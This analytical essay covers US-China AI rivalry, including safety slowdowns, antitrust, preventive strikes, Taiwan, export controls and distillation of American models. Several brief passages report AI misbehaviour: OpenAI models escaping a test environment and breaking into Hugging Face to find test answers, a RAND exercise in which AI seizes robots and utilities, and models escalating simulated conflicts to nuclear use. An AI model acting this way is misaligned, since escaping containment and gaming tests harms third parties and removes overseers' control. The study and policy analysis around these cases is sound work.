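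One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of training and would have spent the six weeks refining those models anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. A third suggested that American companies had made distillation much harder, that Chinese developers were falling behind as a result, and that Anthropic therefore worried less about them. If that is right, the delay supports the theory it appears to contradict, because the company became more careful when pressure from China eased. Amodei's essay partly fits this reading. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

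A Chinese company has also given up some capability for safety. In October 2026 Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to make the model less useful to criminals. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot still kept about five-sixths of the possible improvement.

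Removing the data makes particular sense for an open-weight model. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and block it, but Moonshot loses that control once it publishes the weights. The removal probably lost Moonshot little business, since few customers choose a model for its skill at attacking networks. Rivalry may even have encouraged it, because American and British government testers had examined the previous Kimi model's hacking abilities, and a Chinese company that wants foreign customers has a reason to reassure them. Moonshot's choice is therefore good evidence that a trailing company will accept a small loss for safety, but we can't infer much from it about what the company would do if safety threatened its main business.

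Accidents can also lead labs to slow down despite competitive pressure. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to the test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Fortune (2026) observed that by September OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing over which took safety more seriously, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a more capable product.

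Rivalry can raise standards, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some recruits praise a practice just to fit in. Anthropic published the first safety policy in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted something similar.

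This mechanism depends on researchers being able to choose between employers. It should work well among companies in San Francisco but poorly between the United States and China, especially now that Beijing restricts foreign travel by its leading AI engineers. Competition among US companies may therefore both weaken and strengthen safety effort, while competition with China lacks at least one of the forces that strengthen safety effort.

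### Why American companies cannot simply agree to slow down

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". The signatories are good witnesses to this pressure because they work inside the companies, but the statement does not distinguish pressure from American rivals from pressure from Chinese ones. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, thinks competition among American companies is enough to prevent a slowdown: "I'm not even talking China—Elon Musk would never slow down." But Musk and Altman both responded favourably when Amodei proposed a slowdown in September.

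Companies that would slow down only if their competitors did too could make an agreement, but American antitrust law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to release better models more slowly would limit what customers can buy.

Good intentions are a weak defence in US antitrust law. An association of professional engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the association and held that nobody can defend such a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety would be making much the same claim.

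The US government has also used antitrust law against an agreement about the pace of technology. In 1969 it accused the large American car makers of conspiring not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. They were holding back a technology that protected the public, so courts might be more sympathetic to an agreement to hold back a dangerous one. But American courts mostly judge agreements by their effect on competition, not by whether they save lives.

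Companies still have several lawful options. Each can slow down alone, as Anthropic did. They can usually share safety research and develop common tests, provided that each decides for itself when to release a model. They can also lobby together for regulation, because the Supreme Court has protected joint appeals to the government since the 1960s. If Congress then required everyone to wait 60 days, the companies would be obeying a law rather than making a private deal. The Defense Production Act already lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and it gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies.

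Anything that binds several companies to a slower pace therefore needs the US government's help. China matters most here, because officials who think a slowdown would hand it victory have little reason to permit one. A company that does not want to slow down can also use antitrust law as an excuse, saying that the law prevents it from discussing the matter.

### How to isolate the effect of rivalry

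The ideal comparison would be between companies that face different amounts of Chinese competition but are otherwise alike. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 comes close to allowing this, because it was sudden and affected some companies more than others. A company that sells cheap access to its models could quickly lose customers to DeepSeek, while one that sells mainly to American government agencies faced less risk because those agencies are unlikely to buy from a Chinese developer.

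Suppose a company heavily exposed to Chinese competition cut its model testing from 40 days to 25 after DeepSeek's success, while a less exposed company went from 40 days to 35. Better tools and general impatience in the industry might have shortened testing at both. The best estimate of the effect of Chinese competition would be the extra ten days that the more exposed company cut. Looking only at that company before and after would wrongly attribute all 15 days to Chinese competition.

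These numbers are invented, and real ones would be harder to interpret. Only a handful of companies lead the field, each with a few major releases a year, so one unusual model could change the result. The models compared would also have to be similar, since a more dangerous one needs more testing. And DeepSeek's success frightened investors across American technology, so even the second company might have felt some pressure to hurry.

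A comparison like this would measure the effect of commercial competition from China. Testing the effect of rivalry between the governments requires a different approach, such as checking whether safety effort rises when relations improve. September 2026 would be hard to use for this. Xi Jinping visited Washington that month and the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, but American companies also signed the White House accord on safety audits, and the summer's accidents had already alarmed the industry. Any improvement in safety that autumn could have come from the accord or the accidents rather than from better relations.

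Researchers would learn more from better records than from better statistics. For each major model, they would need to know how many days passed between the end of training and release, how many people tested the model, and how much compute the testers used. They would also need the company's internal reasons for choosing the release date, which might show whether managers were watching DeepSeek, Google or the share price. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and these evaluators could start collecting this information now.

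## How the rivalry could lead to an attack or a war

Careless AI development makes accidents more likely, and an accident can start a war between hostile governments. The rivalry could also lead one government to attack the other's AI programme to keep it from getting ahead. The two might fight over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Armed forces that use AI to act faster would also have less time to discover that a warning was false.

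### Attacking a rival's AI programme

A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set aside the technical forecasts and examine when the approach of AGI would tempt leaders to do this. They find that an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, and that change is so fast that they will soon lose the chance to stop it.

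The newsletter Import AI (2025) asks whether people who advise governments should tell officials how powerful AI may become or avoid the subject. Officials need to understand AI to prepare for it, but understanding it might also make them more willing to attack.

A leader who expects all this would still have reason to attack only if the attack would delay the rival long enough to matter, the retaliation would be bearable, and there were no easier option, such as copying the rival's model. Delaney points out that a very fast intelligence explosion might be over before China noticed it, while slow progress would let China stay close enough to avoid American domination. The motive for an attack is therefore strongest if the critical period lasts from some months to a few years.

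Leaders would have to judge all this with poor information. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty could make them more eager to act, but could also deter them from taking a great risk over a danger they cannot measure.

The United States has considered a preventive attack on China before. In 1963 and 1964, American officials studied ways to destroy China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb, and sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action. China could not have struck American cities in return, but President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers still decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964. China tested its first bomb a month later. Israel has bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so an attack on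 either country's AI programme would be far more dangerous than the attack Johnson rejected.

The published version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. If this is right, the greater danger is that a country that already has AGI, most likely the United States, attacks a rival that is about to get it. The usual picture is the reverse, with China attacking an American project because China is losing the race.

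A country with AGI might plausibly attack a rival to keep its monopoly, because it would no longer have to guess what AGI can do and may have better means of attack. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it, although some Americans proposed doing so. One reason was that the war would have been enormous, since the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe. A state with AGI might find the decision easier if it thought it could cripple a rival's laboratories by cyberattack without killing anyone.

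### Could AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

A country with nuclear weapons can punish almost any attack, so the risk of war depends heavily on whether AI could take that ability away. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AI could not do so reliably, and that even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage from AGI therefore could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

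Simple arithmetic supports Fearon. Suppose an attacker has to destroy 100 submarines and missile launchers, and has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the results are independent, its chance of destroying all of them is about 37%. At 99.9% each, the chance is about 90%, which still leaves a one in ten risk of nuclear retaliation. In reality the results would not be independent, because a sensor that could find one submarine might find them all, or the same decoy might fool it every time. The attack could therefore go much better or much worse than these figures suggest.

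OpenAI's paper on international security gives a reason to worry more. In its hypothetical scenario, AI makes research on detecting submarines advance ten times faster by 2030, and the field makes a century of progress by 2040. The United States plans to build 12 new Columbia-class missile submarines, designed to serve for decades. Under this scenario, before the last one's first patrol, the science of detection would be 50 years beyond what its designers expected for the end of its service.

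The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and research on hiding submarines might speed up as well. But a navy cannot replace submarine hulls as quickly as an enemy can improve its sonar software. Fearon's argument is therefore stronger for defences that a country can change quickly, such as decoys and patrol routes, than for the submarines themselves. The OpenAI example describes a greater threat to the United States than to China, which keeps most of its warheads on land.

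According to *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, governments that agreed with Fearon would have less reason to attack, hurry or work in secret. Fearon is more worried that AGI will help small groups make biological or chemical weapons, and bombing a rival's data centres would do little to prevent that.

But governments may not agree with him. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns in the collection that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thinks its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear weapons.

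Sarah Kreps, another contributor, thinks the worst period will be the one before AGI arrives, when neither side knows what the other has. She concludes that a faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten that period. Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger, since it leads developers to cut corners. Kreps's proposal also depends heavily on openness, because a faster race in secret would give each side less time to learn what the other was doing. But rivalry gives both sides a reason for secrecy.

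### When the danger would be greatest

CNAS divides the approach to AGI into four phases. The table adds the motives for attack that follow from the arguments above.

| Phase | Who might attack | What might hold them back |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries are pursuing AGI | Either, if it expects to lose | There is still time to catch up |
| One is about to reach it | The other, to prevent a monopoly | Retaliation, and the hope of copying the result |
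| One has it and the other does not | The one that has it, to keep its monopoly; the other, out of fear | The weaker side's nuclear weapons |
| Both have it | Either, in a crisis, if striking first seems to help | Neither can keep AGI from the other any longer |

If Burdette and Demelash are right, the danger is greatest in the third phase, especially near its end, when the rival is about to catch up. With the average American lead of seven months, the phase might last only that long. That would leave little time to decide on a war and prepare for it, so a small lead could reduce the risk of this kind of attack. A lead of several years would give the country ahead time to see its rival approaching and plan how to stop it.

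The phases may also be hard to tell apart. CNAS notes that AGI might arrive gradually or without being visible to outsiders. Chinese leaders could then believe that the United States already had AGI while US leaders thought both countries were still working towards it. A company's announcement would not settle the question, because companies define AGI differently and gain publicity from claiming it.

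Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, considers in the CNAS report what the United States should do if China is about to get there first, for example through a surprise breakthrough, perhaps in robotics. CNAS recommends running an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene, and preparing to copy or steal the technology. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the possible measures range from diplomacy to military strikes on Chinese data centres. Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war (translated in the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*). William Hartung, an arms analyst in Washington, called the idea of striking data centres for what they might do later "the height of recklessness".

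Stealing the technology would often work better than bombing it. Theft would end China's monopoly without killing anyone, whereas a strike might set China back a few months and give it a reason for war. But Chinese officials can also read the CNAS report, and they may respond by hiding and protecting their data centres. There is already a precedent for attacking data centres, since Iran attacked Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its war with the United States.

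### A war over Taiwan

China claims Taiwan as its territory. The United States sells Taiwan weapons and has traditionally avoided saying whether it would fight to defend the island. A war could begin there for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a declaration of independence. AI makes Taiwan more important to both sides because both need the chips made there.

The less China depends on Taiwanese chips, the less they protect Taiwan. Many people have hoped that the chips would protect it because China would suffer if production stopped, but the United States now uses far more of them than China does. Suppose the United States adds 72 units of AI compute a year and China adds 10, roughly in line with Epoch AI's estimate. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that 90% of the American supply depends on Taiwan, but only half of China's. If a war stopped production, the United States would add about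 seven units a year and China five. The American advantage in new compute would fall from about seven to one to less than one and a half to one. American companies would keep the chips they already had, so their overall lead would shrink slowly.

China would be unlikely to start a war for this reason alone. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or a tenth of its annual output, and China would bear a large part of that. China also could not expect to capture working factories. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would make them inoperable because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers.

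A blockade is harder to interpret than an invasion. If Chinese coastguard ships began inspecting cargo from Taiwan, Beijing could call it a customs matter. American officials who believed that a few months' lead in AI could be decisive might see the same inspections as an attack on their AI programme, especially if chip shipments stopped.

A war that began over Taiwan could also lead to attacks on AI projects. Delaney thinks Chinese attacks on data centres in the United States, which now seem outlandish, would seem less so once the two countries were fighting. A leader who would never start a war to stop an AI project might still attack the project if a war were already under way.

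Some of the fighting would probably involve computer networks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that cyberattacks have so far had mostly limited effects mainly because expert attackers are scarce. AI could relieve that shortage. *Red Kraken*, a game from the Washington think tank CSIS, explored AI-enabled Chinese attacks on American transport. The two sides competed over five traditional targets, such as ports and railways, and five that involved AI, such as the software that plans deliveries.

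In the first move, the American team spread its defences widely. The Chinese side concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days, while trains and aircraft kept running. A simple version of the rules shows why defence was difficult. If each side had 30 tokens and the defender put three on each of ten targets, an attacker could put six on each of five targets and win all of them. The defender would keep the other five, but the attacker could choose the targets that mattered most, which in a Taiwan crisis might be the ports from which the United States ships its forces. According to ThreatCluster's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Simulated in Taiwan Crisis War Game*, members of Congress played a CSIS game on the same theme on 22 July 2026 and discussed which networks to defend first and how to work with the private companies that run them.

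### Accidents that look like attacks

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into Pentagon computers. Some officials suspected Iraq. Investigators eventually traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them.

AI agents could cause more cases like this. If the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Chinese investigators might have traced the attack to an American laboratory quite easily but still been wrong about the motive.

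An American denial would not help much, because the United States would probably deny a deliberate attack too. Suppose that during a crisis, Chinese officials think there is a 50% chance that an intrusion was deliberate. They are certain that the United States would deny intent after an accident, and 90% sure that it would do so after a deliberate attack. A denial should then lower their estimate only to about 47%. Detailed records of what the agents did might be more persuasive. If records pointing to an accident were 80% likely after a real accident and only 10% likely after a deliberate attack, seeing them should lower the estimate from 50% to about 11%. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that the hotline for AI incidents agreed in September will be most useful if the caller has evidence to share.

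The company might hesitate to provide the records because they could reveal how its models work. Its lawyers might also warn against admitting fault. Resolving this could take weeks in peacetime, but a government that thinks it is under attack may not wait that long.

A more serious loss of control would be harder to explain. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, which was run four times with a simulated committee of the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, AI takes control of robots, drones and systems that run water and power supplies. A government facing this would have to decide whether a foreign state was responsible. If the AI had come from a rival's laboratory, the rival would be reluctant to admit that it had lost control of its own technology, but staying silent would make the accident look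 more like an attack.

### Less time to check

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. He was right, and the alarm had been triggered by sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov had only minutes, but that was enough time to consider whether the report made sense.

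Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would encourage armed forces to automate more of their decisions, which would leave less time for such questions. Each side has a reason to follow the other, because if American forces can find and hit a target in five minutes, a Chinese commander who needs 30 minutes to confirm an order may lose the weapons before using them. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of them would keep to this, because automation might appeal most to weaker states that were losing ground. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders.

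AI may also make different mistakes from people. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne's suggestion that an AI designed to treat both sides as perfectly rational might have blundered in the Cuban missile crisis, where American and Soviet officials avoided war. An enemy can also deceive AI systems. A secret cyberattack might leave a government confident of winning because it does not know that its weapons are compromised.

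CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* discusses the fear of "flash wars", in which automated systems on each side respond to the other faster than people can intervene. The name recalls the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9% before they mostly recovered, all in under an hour. Stock exchanges can suspend trading and cancel some of the sales, but armed forces have no similar way to undo an attack.

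In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models act as the leaders of eight fictional countries. All five models tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Those models were far weaker than today's, so the experiment is poor evidence of how current ones would behave.

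AI could also make false alarms less common. A system that compared satellite, radar and seismic data within seconds might have shown Petrov that no missiles were coming. Whether AI makes war more or less likely depends partly on how commanders use the time it saves. They could check a warning more thoroughly or respond sooner, and they are more likely to respond sooner if they fear a faster enemy.

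### What officials did in an exercise

In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) tested how American policymakers might respond to a Chinese attempt to reach AGI. They ran an exercise called Two Moonshots six times. A facilitator played the president's national security adviser, and participants had to recommend what the president should do.

Participants first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. That is about two-fifths of what American firms spent on AI in 2025, but seven times the yearly average of the Bank of China's programme for AI and robotics. Participants then learned that a leading American company had passed a threshold it claimed was AGI and wanted direct support from the government.

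Participants' advice depended on what they already believed. Those who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage gave more serious thought to options that could destabilise relations with China. They also wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Many recommendations were less dramatic, such as investing more, relaxing energy regulations and giving laboratories access to classified data.

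These results fit Burdette and Demelash's argument that beliefs about AGI affect the risk of an attack. Participants wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a claim of AGI was true and whether it would bring a lasting advantage. If officials cannot do this, they may respond to a wrong claim by bypassing the usual procedures that might have caught the mistake.

An exercise like this cannot measure how likely a war is. Even if nobody recommended an attack in six independent runs, the true chance of such a recommendation in any one run could be as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The designers also choose the events in the scenario, and they assumed that China would start a crash programme, which is one of the main things people disagree about. American participants can only guess how Chinese leaders would react.

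Exercises are more useful for finding out what officials would need to know and which disagreements would matter most under pressure. They can also provide some evidence about restraint. For *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied records of Cold War games and found that American officials were often reluctant to use nuclear weapons even in a game, where nobody would have died. Real leaders would have stronger reasons for caution, but they would also face fear and exhaustion that a game cannot reproduce.

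### A capability that China cannot measure

In December 2026, a discovery gave the US government knowledge that the Chinese government could not easily assess. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models, and told the US government before telling the public.

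The companies did not name the affected algorithms or explain their methods. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record. The Financial Times reported that the discovery does not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

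Chinese officials therefore know that the American government learned of the weaknesses first, but they do not know which systems are vulnerable or how much computing power an attack would need. They also cannot tell whether American spies have used the discovery, and the absence of any sign gives them little reassurance. During the Second World War, Germany kept using its Enigma machines because it never realised that Britain was reading messages encrypted with them.

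China uses its own encryption standards for many official systems, and the public statements do not reveal whether those standards have similar flaws. If Chinese commanders feared that the United States could read or forge their orders, they might give local officers more freedom to act without instructions from Beijing. That would protect against forged orders, but more people could then start a war by mistake.

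This discovery may be less dangerous than it could have been. A government that wanted to exploit it for as long as possible would have preferred to keep it secret. The announcement warned everyone, including Chinese users, who can also read the newer American standards. China has also been looking for its own replacement standards since 2025. However, new encryption will not protect messages that American agencies have already recorded, so the discovery could still help them read old secrets after China has switched.

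The advantage may also be short-lived. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third could too. A Chinese laboratory seven months behind might have a model that could do the same by about July 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving to the newer standards in the first half of that year. Organisations that take longer could then be vulnerable to both countries.

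## Do chip controls slow China or feed the rivalry?

How soon a Chinese laboratory could repeat that discovery depends partly on how many advanced chips it can use. Since 2022 the United States has tried to restrict China's access to these chips with export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or computing services abroad. Supporters say the controls slow China down. Critics say they push China to make its own chips and convince its leaders that the United States wants to keep their country weak. Both could be right, because the controls could delay China for several years and still leave it more self-reliant and more suspicious.

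### From chip limits to a rare-earth truce

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and many of the tools for making them. It said China was using such chips for military systems and human rights abuses. Nvidia then designed chips for China that stayed just inside the limits, with slower connections to other chips but similar processing power. BIS tightened the limits in October 2023 to cover these chips. BIS also restricted more kinds of chipmaking equipment and required licences to send such equipment to 21 more countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

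China answered with limits on mineral exports. On 30 June 2023, under American pressure, the Netherlands published its own limits on exports of chipmaking tools. Three days later, China announced that exporters would need a licence for gallium and germanium, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. On 2 December 2024, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, a component of leading AI chips. The next day, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

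In 2025 the dispute over chips merged with one over tariffs. Two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs in April, China began to require licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it ran out of magnets. In July the United States let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a weaker chip whose sale it had blocked in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of a deal over magnets.

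The largest exchange came that autumn. In late September Washington extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. Ten days later Beijing announced that even foreign manufacturers would need its permission to export some products containing traces of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. On 30 October he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and each government suspended its newest measures for a year. The technology analyst Paul Triolo, in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, describes the bargain as a pledge that neither side would take steps the other saw as major escalations.

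### Licensed chips that China would not take

On 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after Busan, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026). The H200 is a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips but much more powerful than the H20. The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the government would refuse such sales and introduced case-by-case review.

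Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported in September that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each. In July an American trade official said very few had arrived, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them.

The licensed chips could have raised China's compute by more than a third. Ten companies buying 75,000 H200s each would have bought 750,000, and an H200 has the same processing speed as an H100. Epoch AI's figures on smuggling imply that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025.

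Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina that Chinese leaders disagreed over whether the purchases would deepen dependence on American technology. The country's AI companies wanted the chips, which had no real domestic substitute for some of their work. Security officials would accept them at most as a stopgap while China built its own. Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS adds that Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and that Beijing may find depending on Taiwan even harder to accept than depending on Nvidia.

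This refusal makes some of China's chip shortage Beijing's own choice, so the shortage can't all be credited to or blamed on American policy. Loosening the controls also failed to restore the old trade, which suggests that the distrust they helped create outlasts them. But refusing H200s was easier for Chinese companies while they could rent newer chips abroad.

### Renting chips abroad

For years, Chinese companies could legally rent computing power from chips they could not import, such as Blackwell chips in Malaysia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

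Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even for use abroad. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system issued in the Biden administration's last days, and some exporters treated this as a chance to supply Chinese companies abroad without a licence. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that the 2023 requirement still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). Nobody had published a count of the chips shipped in the meantime, and NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* noted that data centres could keep using them.

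The rule on renting took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. Suppliers also need licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, from which BIS thinks chips are especially likely to reach China. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the full effect will not appear before mid-February 2027.

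"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same score, so it used more than twice the limit. A company could stay below the limit by renting from several data centres, but BIS counts centres together if they are linked to work as one. Small, separate clusters are useful for experiments and for serving customers, but much less useful for training one large model.

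The rule is meant to make it harder for such companies to use American chips "to train advanced SI models", according to its text as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). SI, or super intelligence, is the new official term for AI in general, so BIS is not alleging that China is close to superintelligence in the older sense.

### Copying American models

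American officials think Chinese developers also make up for scarce chips by copying. In the weeks before the May 2026 summit, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* counted the memo among several moves by officials who wanted to undercut the case for better relations.

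The main method at issue is distillation. A developer sends a large set of questions and tasks to a stronger model and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the model reveals. It discards poor answers, such as code that fails a test, and trains its own model to produce answers like the rest. This is cheap because the stronger model's owner has already paid for the trial and error behind the good answers. At a hypothetical price of $15 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $30,000. The developer still needs chips to build a capable model before distillation and to serve customers afterwards.

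Someone trying to copy a model can ask questions that look like any customer's and spread them over many accounts. American laboratories can limit accounts, hide their models' reasoning and look for suspicious patterns, but strict measures will also block some honest customers.

According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Kratsios accused Moonshot in July of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model through an internal platform that switched between means of access to avoid detection. He also said it had acquired servers containing GB300s, a type of Blackwell chip, and had used others in Thailand, in breach of export rules. Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

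Some parts of this accusation are stronger than others. Buying the servers without a licence would have broken the 2023 rule. Using somebody else's chips in Thailand may have been legal in July, given BIS's earlier opinions. Morrison Foerster calls the government's newer claims about the legality of such past arrangements "contestable". Any answers copied from Fable 5 could probably have shaped only the last stages of K3's training. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June and Moonshot released K3 about five weeks later, while the first stage of training a large model usually takes months.

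Stronger evidence that distillation matters came in November, after American companies had become better at preventing it. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the Chinese company Z.AI (also called Zhipu) had missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter said that safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed that a federal agency write guidance on stopping distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

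### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Washington has also restricted access to the models themselves. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with export controls. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had pressed the company to disable both models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. The newspaper gave no source for this, and Anthropic did not respond to its questions, so the link to China is much less certain than the suspension.

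The newspaper also did not report whether hackers had used the models to attack someone else or had tried to steal them. Switching the models off would have immediately stopped hackers from using them in attacks, but it would also have cut off every honest customer. If the hackers were trying to steal the models, better protection of the weights would have mattered more than cutting off customers.

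An episode like this can alarm China even if the American government only wants to stop criminals. In a May article for DigiChina, Lee describes a fear in Beijing that American companies will develop powerful hacking tools, deny China access to them and leave Chinese networks exposed. She was writing about an earlier Mythos model that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. Chinese officials had at first dismissed its abilities as hype or as a pretext for keeping China out, but had since become more concerned. That concern also gives Beijing a reason to discuss rules against misuse.

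### How much time the controls cost

People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that the company releases a major model about every six months and expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Moonshot would then be further behind the frontier on average, even if each new model came as close to it at release as the last. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when Moonshot published its weights. With six months between releases, that lag would grow to eight months before the next model appeared, for an average of five. With 12 months between releases, it would grow to 14, for an average of eight.

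The three extra months apply to one company, and other Chinese developers may release models in between. The people who spoke about Moonshot may also have had a reason to exaggerate, since a dire forecast might persuade Beijing to let in the H200s. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said much the same in 2024, before his company was famous abroad. He told an interviewer that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

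Over the long run, the average gap of seven months did not clearly widen as the controls tightened. This might mean the controls do little, or that China would have caught up without them. A rough calculation supports the second explanation. If the compute used to train the best models quadruples every year, a country with a seventh as much compute would be about 17 months behind, if nothing else mattered. China's lag is smaller, so other factors must be reducing it, such as more efficient methods, copying, or rented chips that don't appear in the national total.

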